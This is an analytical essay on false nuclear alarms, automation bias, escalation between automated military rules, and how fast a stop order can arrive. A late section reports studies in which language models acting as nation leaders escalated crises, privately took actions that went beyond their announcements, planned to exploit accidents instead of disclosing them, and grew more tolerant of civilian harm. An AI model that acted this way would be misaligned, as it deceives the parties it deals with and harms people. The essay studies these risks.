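The power to cancel a launch prevents an accident only if someone notices that the warning is false and acts in time. The trade-off between fixed and revisable plans therefore depends heavily on how often people do this, but nobody has measured that rate for nuclear warnings. The evidence comes from a few famous alarms, from accidents with other automated systems, and from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

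### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. The same warning appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre. The warning came from test software that simulated an attack and had somehow entered the live warning system. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

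Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown reported that within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles were also working and had detected none, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. Both kinds of sensor sent data straight to the other command centres, so an error in NORAD's computer could not corrupt everything the officers saw. By Brown's account, they judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data first appeared to NORAD's assessment.

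Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that neither had happened. He had a motive to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and could question everyone involved.

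### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Podvig reconstructed the night of 3 June for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) from accounts that disagree on some of the timing.

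| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. |
| 2:27 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
| 2:29 | The screen has cleared. Crews shut down their engines but stay aboard. |
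| 2:31 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts. |
| 2:49 | He upgrades it to a conference that includes more senior officers. |
| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack. |
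| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the false alert as an error within minutes. The officers doubted it because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. At one point a screen apparently showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

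Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the machine and that the country had not been close to war. They also defended the order to start the engines, because bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. But GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

Podvig asks why the incident lasted 33 minutes, since NORAD had said there was no attack well before the senior officers joined. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer upgraded the conference in order to end the incident, but Podvig finds this too generous. On 6 June, NORAD reran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings reappeared. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, and it stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

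Both alarms count as caught under the definition of the catch rate, because nobody launched anything. But the officers disbelieved the screen long before they stopped following the procedure it had set off. If the procedure had included an irreversible step, their disbelief might have come too late.

Carter's adviser Brzezinski came within a minute of calling the president about a false warning. He was told by telephone at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, and then that it was 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he had decided to wait for confirmation before waking Carter. This left time for a third call, in which he heard that the other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of the calls.

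### What Petrov had to go on

In the Soviet alarm of 1983, Petrov had much less to check. He was in command of a warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The satellite system reported one missile, then four more. "For 15 seconds, we were in a state of shock," he later said in an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). He decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false.

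Accounts differ on what Petrov did next, and one semi-official Russian account even puts the episode in July. According to a press report in the National Security Archive's collection, he decided not to notify his superiors. Podvig writes in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that he called the command centre above him and insisted that the alarm was false. The second version is more plausible, since an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and keeping quiet would not have withdrawn it. Podvig also doubts that Petrov alone prevented a strike, because others would have had to confirm the attack and order a response.

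Petrov also distrusted the new satellites, which Physics Today gives as a third reason for his decision, besides the small number of missiles and the lack of ground radar detections. Radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after launch, so they would have shown nothing in the first five minutes of a real attack either. The lack of detections became evidence only later, and Petrov could not relax until about 23 minutes had passed.

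Petrov had only his knowledge of the equipment and his idea of how a war would start. He was an engineer who had worked on the satellite system, and an attack with five missiles did not match his training, according to the Sun Journal. His reasoning was good, but it would have failed against an enemy who began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Unlike the Americans in 1979 and 1980, he could not check another sensor, so he had to guess.

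### How much the good record proves

Hart and Goldwater's figures allow a rough check on the catch rate. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 the American command posts held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. None led to the final kind of conference, which would have brought in the president. If all 147 were equally good tests, the miss rate would very probably be below about 2 percent. (With no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.)

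Most of those detections were routine, though, and only four reached senior officers. Four successes out of four are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a catch rate as low as 47 percent. Counting Petrov's alarm as a fifth raises that lower bound to 55 percent. The record is also biased toward successes, because missing a serious alarm might have led to a nuclear war that left no one to record the failure.

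The American alarms also came outside an acute crisis. Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have gone further if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation. The officers may also be getting credit that belongs to engineers. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attributes the absence of disaster mostly to very conservative design. I don't think the two explanations conflict much, because engineers chose to include separate sensor lines, which gave the officers something to check.

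### Two military shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system had worked as designed. Crew members had reported a descending F-14 fighter, but the system's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) gives nearly the opposite account, treating the case as one of over-trust in which Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew believed it.

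Fogarty thought one operator had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. He attributed much of the rest to stress and to people unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft. The captain of a nearby American frigate, which was tracking the same aircraft, had judged it harmless.

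This finding weakens the case for revisable plans more than evidence of over-trust would have. Their defenders' formula includes the false alarms that people stop, but not the ones that people create. Better design might have helped, since the ship's large displays did not show altitude and Fogarty recommended adding it. Leveson argues that most "operator error" comes from systems that make the error inevitable.

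The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit the over-trust explanation much better. In March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was working without its full communications equipment, which was still in transit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

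Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. Depp and Scharre say that humans were in the loop in both shootdowns but, in their view, not effectively in control.

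The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, while the Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that always believed it would be wrong about nearly a third of its alarms. The imbalance is greater in nuclear warning, where every alarm of an attack so far has been false.

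### When pilots should obey the machine

People in civil aviation have drawn opposite lessons from different accidents. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had collision-warning systems that exchanged signals to work out which plane should climb and which should descend. A Swiss controller, alone on duty and late in noticing the danger, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their warning system told them to climb. They followed the controller and kept descending, while the cargo crew followed their own system and also descended. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

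German investigators named the controller's late action and the Russian crew's decision to go against the warning system as the immediate causes. They also blamed inconsistent rules on whether the controller or the warning system should take priority. International rules later stated explicitly that pilots must follow the collision warning even if a controller says otherwise.

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. An automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down when it calculated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the air. It relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, MCAS kept pushing. In the first crash, the Lion Air crew, whose flight manuals did not mention MCAS, countered it more than 20 times before losing control. In the second, the Ethiopian Airlines crew disconnected the motor that MCAS used, but the aircraft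 was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand.

American investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds, but had not tested how they would cope with the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault, disconnected the motor and landed safely.

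These lessons are compatible, because whether a person should make the final decision depends on whether the person or the machine has better evidence at that moment. At Überlingen the machine received data directly from the other aircraft and could coordinate both crews in the half-minute that remained, which the controller could not do. In the 737 MAX one bad sensor could make the machine respond wrongly, while the pilots could see or feel that the aircraft was diving. A missile-warning officer with access to separate sensors is in a better position than the Überlingen controller was, but an officer who sees only a computer's conclusion may not be.

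### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-trust it, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also affected how far people deferred.

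An undergraduate thesis experiment came closer to Petrov's situation. Its 113 participants worked through five imagined nuclear crises with North Korea. For each crisis, they had 25 warning indicators and a minute and 45 seconds. Some also saw an AI risk assessment. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI system put the chance of attack at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

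| Group | Share who launched in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI advice that had been plainly wrong once | 9.1% |

The percentages correspond to about 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, so a few different answers would change the result. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and there was no group with a human adviser, so some may have been deferring to advice in general. As a rough guide to scale, if refusing to launch counts as catching the false alarm, reliable-looking advice cut the catch rate from 91 to 69 percent. In the earlier invented example, a fixed plan broke even at a catch rate of 10 percent, so a bias of this size would not have made it the better choice.

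Doctors are a useful comparison because they are experts working in their own field. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 percent, and those with error-free advice scored 85 percent. The training therefore did not fully protect them from bad advice, though this comparison doesn't show how they would have scored with no advice.

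Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. The experts dropped initially correct estimates in favour of wrong AI advice 7 percent of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make them rely more heavily on the bad advice when they accepted it. The experiment is weak evidence of how people would treat a machine's advice if they believed that missiles would land in ten minutes.

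### What raises the catch rate

Independent evidence did the most to help people catch the American false alarms, but it has to stay independent until it reaches the person who decides. Two sensors are little help if a single faulty chip can alter the data the officer sees from both. After June 1980, NORAD added a display of what it was sending to other command posts, which its staff previously could not see. It also removed the missile counts from the messages used to check the communication lines. A document in the National Security Archive's collection describes a secure telephone link kept open so that people could override false computer warnings by voice.

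A similar precaution had already worked that March. In the second incident described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a mistake with a switch at a ground station in Australia sent test data out as real. The staff had briefed every user 72 hours earlier and had a voice line open, and everyone recognised the error at once.

Depp and Scharre suggest that two AI systems with different algorithms and training data could be used to check each other. The thesis experiment suggests that the second system is a poor check if it reads the first one's conclusion. In the last crisis, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never launched without the AI assessment, but with it they launched in 90 and 40 percent of runs, respectively. There were only ten runs of each kind, and both models are now old. Wording matters for people too. Depp and Scharre point out that an analyst who reads that a missile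 is "fueling" may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" already contains a judgment that the system may have no basis for.

Extra time helps if new evidence arrives during it. The Patriot crew needed to wait only a little longer to see the Tornado change course, and Petrov needed the minutes it would have taken radars to detect real missiles. But on 6 June 1980, Strategic Air Command learned nothing new in its last 13 minutes on alert.

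The thesis experiment suggests that training should let people see the system fail. After one obvious mistake, the launch rate returned to about what it was without AI advice, while the physicians were still vulnerable to mistakes after 20 hours of instruction. Both studies were small and they involved different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Military exercises could test the idea cheaply by inserting false warnings among the simulated attacks. The simulated attacks would need to look real, or officers might learn to dismiss every warning.

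Officers also need permission to act on their doubts. Petrov was certain that nobody would have criticized him for reporting an attack, so he could have protected his career by passing on a warning that endangered everybody else. Podvig thinks the American operators of 1980 might have stopped sooner if their checklist had included an option to distrust the display. Until that June, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. The new instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the sensors first.

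## What happens when automated rules meet each other

An officer who doubts a warning can check it against another sensor, but this doesn't help if the attack is real and the other side's automated system launched it in response to something his own side's system did. Two such systems can start a war even when both work exactly as designed, because neither designer controls the other's rule.

### How two sensible rules can escalate

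Two states, A and B, might each program their border defences to answer any strike at 1.5 times its size. Either government could justify this rule. An attacker who expects to lose more than he inflicts has good reason to hold back, and if he strikes anyway but does not respond to the reply, the exchange ends after one modest retaliation.

Now one of A's drones accidentally launches a strike of size 1 on B. B replies with 1.5, A answers with 2.25, and the next four replies are about 3.4, 5.1, 7.6 and 11.4. The sixth reply is more than ten times the size of the accident. The governments have six days to notice what is happening if each reply takes a day, but only a minute if each takes ten seconds.

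If state A answers each strike with one *a* times as large, and state B answers with one *b* times as large, each pair of replies multiplies the size by *ab*, and the exchange grows whenever *ab* is above 1. A state with a restrained rule can therefore still be in danger. If A answers at 0.8 times the size of a strike and B at 1.5 times, *ab* is 1.2 and the strikes keep growing. A would have to answer at less than two-thirds to make them shrink, but it can't work out that limit without knowing B's rule. Even two states that mean to reply in exact proportion can escalate. If each side's sensors overstate the damage by 20 percent, the thirteenth reply is more than 10 times the size of the first strike.

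The table shows what happens to the original example when one or both sides limit their automatic replies to a size of 3, or require a person to approve anything larger.

| Rule | Size of the sixth reply | Total of all strikes up to then |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11.4 | 32.2 |
| Both sides limit replies to 3 | 3 | 16.8 |
| Only A limits replies to 3 | 3 | 18.6 |
| A person must approve any reply above 3, and refuses | none | 4.8 |

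A ceiling of 3 stops the attacks from growing, but the exchange continues at 3 a turn until somebody intervenes or runs out of weapons. A can limit both sides by capping only its own attacks, since B then never answers anything larger than 3 and so never goes above 4.5. But A then takes 4.5 for every 3 it delivers, which its government might find hard to explain at home.

A pause does not change the multiplier. If both systems wait an hour after the third reply and then continue, the exchange still reaches 11.4, only an hour later. The pause helps only if someone uses the hour to find out that the first strike was an accident and changes the rule. Human approval has the same weakness, because if an official approves every reply, the total is again 32.2.

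### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial traders have run automated rules against each other for years, and on 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and rebounded within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

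That kept the seller to a small share of the market, but high trading volume did not mean that many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. The official report, quoted by Drum (2010), called this "hot-potato" trading. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their holdings by only about 200. At 9 percent of volume, that much trading would have let the program sell about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times as many as the fast traders had kept.

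By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4 percent.

Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. SEC and CFTC (2010) slides show the Dow Jones index down 3.9 percent at 2:40 and 9.2 percent at its low a few minutes later. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The fall erased $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to Bloomberg data in ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

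CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, disputed the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and it blamed worsening market conditions. CME had a reputation to protect, but the figure makes it harder to believe that the sale alone moved prices so far. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, partly by taking the last contracts at the best price just before the price moved. The crash is therefore good evidence that interacting rules can magnify a disturbance, but weaker evidence that they can create one.

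### Circuit breakers

After the crash, American stock markets adopted circuit breakers for individual stocks, which halt trading for a time when a price swings too violently. The exchange fixes the threshold in advance, and no trader can override it during a panic. But the rule fixes only the halt, which gives people time to revise everything else, whereas Kahn's doomsday machine fixed the attack and left no time to revise anything. Someone who wants military plans to stay revisable can therefore consistently want one part of them, the rule that stops the machines, to be impossible to change in a crisis.

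The five-second pause was too short for anyone to think much, and many of the buyers who came back were presumably computers. A halt of several minutes gives people more time to judge. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, so that traders return together under rules they know in advance and don't race to act first.

The five-second halt applied to everyone trading the E-mini at once. This coordination matters because other pauses that day did harm. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that trading firms' own automatic safety limits made them withdraw, which deepened the fall in shares. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* says regulators' early hypothesis was that this made matters worse.

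The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests adapting automatic trading pauses to military AI. But every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, which can stop both buyer and seller, and no such body stands between two armies. A state whose defences pause while the enemy keeps firing may lose them, which is far worse than the missed bargain a trader risks by pausing. An enemy who knew the threshold could also trigger the pause deliberately before attacking. Markets can also recover in ways that wars can't. Exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, and a falling share price eventually attracts buyers who think the share is cheap. No one can cancel a strike that has landed, and war has no equivalent of those buyers.

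In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Armies run short of missiles, and tanks take hours to arrive even if a computer orders them forward instantly. Runaway exchanges are most plausible where weapons act almost as quickly as decisions are made, as in cyberattacks, missile defence and short-range drone fighting. Nuclear missiles are slower, but two automatic launch systems could cause a catastrophe in a single exchange.

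States could build stopping rules into their own weapons and tell each other about them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, to create a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. The agreement would not halt escalation by itself, but it could give one state some idea of how another's systems would respond, which it needs to judge whether its own rules are safe.

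### Flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls the military version of a flash crash a "flash war". In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warned that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that regulators gave to stock markets.

Scharre set out the argument more fully in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. People are already too slow for some missile defence, which is why the Phalanx has an automatic mode. He expects the area in which only machines can keep up to grow over several decades, until swarms of drones fight along an entire front and commanders can adjust general guidance but not intervene in time. Armies that dislike this change may still adopt it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but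 made them faster. No army can test its systems against the enemy's before a war, so the first real test of how they interact would come during the war.

Scharre also describes how a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means in the situation they face. A programmer writing a fixed rule has to turn the same instruction into a threshold and a size of response, such as the 1.5 in the example.

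The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that speed will be worth the loss of control. Scharre says that armies can choose how to use the technology, and that they have rarely used their existing automatic modes in combat. The Forge, an Australian military publication, reports another objection that uncrewed systems put fewer soldiers at risk and so need not escalate a conflict. Altmann and Sauer, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), expect the opposite, that autonomous weapons will make crises less stable. The objection reported in The Forge also depends on people choosing the response. If a machine responds, the size of the response depends on what somebody programmed in peacetime, even if the public doesn't care about a lost drone.

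In a RAND wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A wargame can show that its players find such an outcome plausible, but it can't show how likely the outcome is.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI might lead to the deaths of nearly everyone. In one scenario, states guard disputed borders with millions of drones and hard-code "red lines" into them. Leaders tighten these rules during negotiations to show toughness. The rules at first cover only a few situations, but they call for excessive counterattacks, so one side's response crosses one of the other's deeper red lines. The fighting spreads into a world war that machines can continue even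 as the people they defend die out.

The start of this story matches the worked example with a multiplier above 1, but the later steps require much more, including drone forces that can sustain themselves through a world war. The most realistic detail may be that leaders let the rules run because reversing the process is difficult in practice and looks weak to voters. Unlike Schelling's drivers, who get into trouble if both throw away their steering wheels, these leaders still have some control but are afraid to use it.

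### Language models as opposing leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested whether language models escalate conflicts by having five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each run eight imaginary nations through a simulated two-week crisis. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

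Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and varied its settings and instructions. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Asking it to balance its aims against the risks cut the score by only 28 percent, and giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by 8 percent.

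These small changes had large effects, though the results come from one model and ten runs of each version. Even under the best settings, scores rose over the fortnight. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, so it can't show whether a more aggressive opponent would have exploited the restraint.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the choice did not have to match the announcement. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often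 went further than it had announced once it had reached the nuclear actions. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

The games also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, even just a threat, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would raise it by up to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. About 86 percent of the games had at least one accident, and two accidents turned a lesser nuclear choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. A model could have told its opponent that a move was an accident, but Payne quotes several that planned instead to profit from the mistake, for instance by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

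Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without one, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities, and it won six of eight games. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In some, the models were told that the enemy was about to strike or planned to overthrow their government, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

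*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) did separate them, in a much simpler game. In each round two models chose whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game. The best result for a model was attacking an opponent that did nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version with four models.

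| Version of the game | Share ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| The same with three players | 81% |
| The same with two players who know it will last ten rounds | 100% |
| The same with two players who don't know the length but can send public messages | 42.5% |

When players know the game ends after round ten, holding back in that round earns nothing later, so each player expects an attack then. That makes restraint in round nine pointless, and so on back to the first round. Non-binding messages helped, which suggests that a pause is more useful if the two sides can talk during it. However, in games with neither messages nor a known end, most wars began in the first round. The game therefore shows how readily models hold back against an unfamiliar opponent, but little about how an exchange of strikes grows.

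In *AI Arms and Influence*, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which models did 6.9 percent of the time. Payne finds this alarming. The scoring probably explains part of it, because territory went to whichever side chose the more escalatory step, so a model that made a concession would usually have lost ground. Real leaders also have populations to protect, which was not part of the models' goal.

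Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. When Claude, whose opponents generally believed its signals, played against itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 was equally credible, and its game against itself ran for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini, which opponents trusted least, took its first nuclear step against itself on turn 1. Three games with such different results can't establish a pattern, but they show that two sides can believe each other's threats and still fight if each takes the other's threat as a reason to act first.

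Escalation during simulations included a growing tolerance of civilian harm by the models, as well as nuclear threats. Across the 90 simulated crises in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a measure of this tolerance rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

None of these models followed a fixed plan. Each reassessed the situation every turn and could have stopped at any point, unlike two states with automatic replies of 1.5. In that respect the models were like two presidents with full power to revise their plans. They often kept escalating anyway, which suggests that the power to stop does little good when whoever holds it expects to lose by stopping. The exact rates are less informative, because the companies have since released newer models that may behave differently.

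A government could simulate two fixed rules to see how they would interact, as the example does in a few lines of arithmetic. But it would need to know the adversary's rule, which the adversary may have hidden or exaggerated to look more frightening.

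## Can a stop order arrive in time and be trusted?

A government that cannot learn its adversary's rules in advance needs a way to stop its own forces when something goes wrong. This is difficult partly because a change of plan during a missile attack has to happen within a few minutes.

### The minutes in a missile attack

Scientists hired by the Pentagon official Herbert York calculated that an intercontinental missile takes 26 minutes and 40 seconds from launch to explosion, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What to Expect if Nuclear War Breaks Out*. The table combines their figures with a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. It also uses an estimate by Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, that the launch process for American silo missiles takes two minutes.

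| Time after launch | Attacker's missile | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Climbing under power | Satellites detect the hot exhaust |
| 4:00 | Climbing under power | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the attack |
| 5:00 | Engines stop, and the warhead coasts through space | |
| 24:40 | Coasting | Last moment to order silo missiles launched before the explosion |
| 25:00 | Warhead re-enters the atmosphere | |
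| 26:40 | Warhead explodes | |

About 20 minutes separate the first assessment from the last useful order. The president's share of that time is usually estimated at under ten minutes, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, puts it at two or three at best. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and takes 15 minutes to arrive, this interval shrinks from 20 minutes to nine. Global Zero expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no warning to assess.

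A president who changed his mind after ordering a launch would have about two minutes before the silo missiles left. Submarines take longer to launch theirs, 12 minutes by Lewis's estimate and 15 according to Bruce Blair. In principle a president could withdraw the order in that time, but Blair, whom the Congressional Research Service cites, said there was no way to reverse it.

Missile-warning officers can gain time by accepting more false alarms. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, finds that American instructions for regional missile warning allow possible false warnings in order to give forces more time. Better software might gain time more safely. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor from its unusual readings. This would save time only if the people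 checking the warning trusted the software enough to skip some of their own checks, which is risky because of automation bias.

### Launch on warning and the second strike

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the attacking missiles land. It exists mainly because silos cannot move, so an enemy knows where they are and a president who waits may lose the missiles inside them. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote the option into the nuclear war plan.

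The opposing argument is that a state with a secure second-strike force can decide later. If its submarines survive, it loses its silo missiles by waiting but can still retaliate. It gains hours or days, and it no longer has to judge whether the warning is false, because it can wait to see whether warheads explode. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) recommended that the United States take its land-based missiles off high alert and remove rapid-launch options from its plans, whether or not Russia did the same. The missiles would stay off alert even in a crisis, which would avoid a race to get them ready again.

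Supporters of the present arrangement reply that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could withstand a first attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Even so, a president who is told that he will lose hundreds of missiles unless he acts within five minutes is under pressure, even if he is free to do nothing.

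Besides submarines, waiting requires that someone with authority survive and that the order reach the boats through a network the enemy has been attacking. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2026 that the Pentagon is replacing many parts of that network. For keeping plans revisable, this work may matter more than new missiles, because a president who trusts the network has less reason to hurry.

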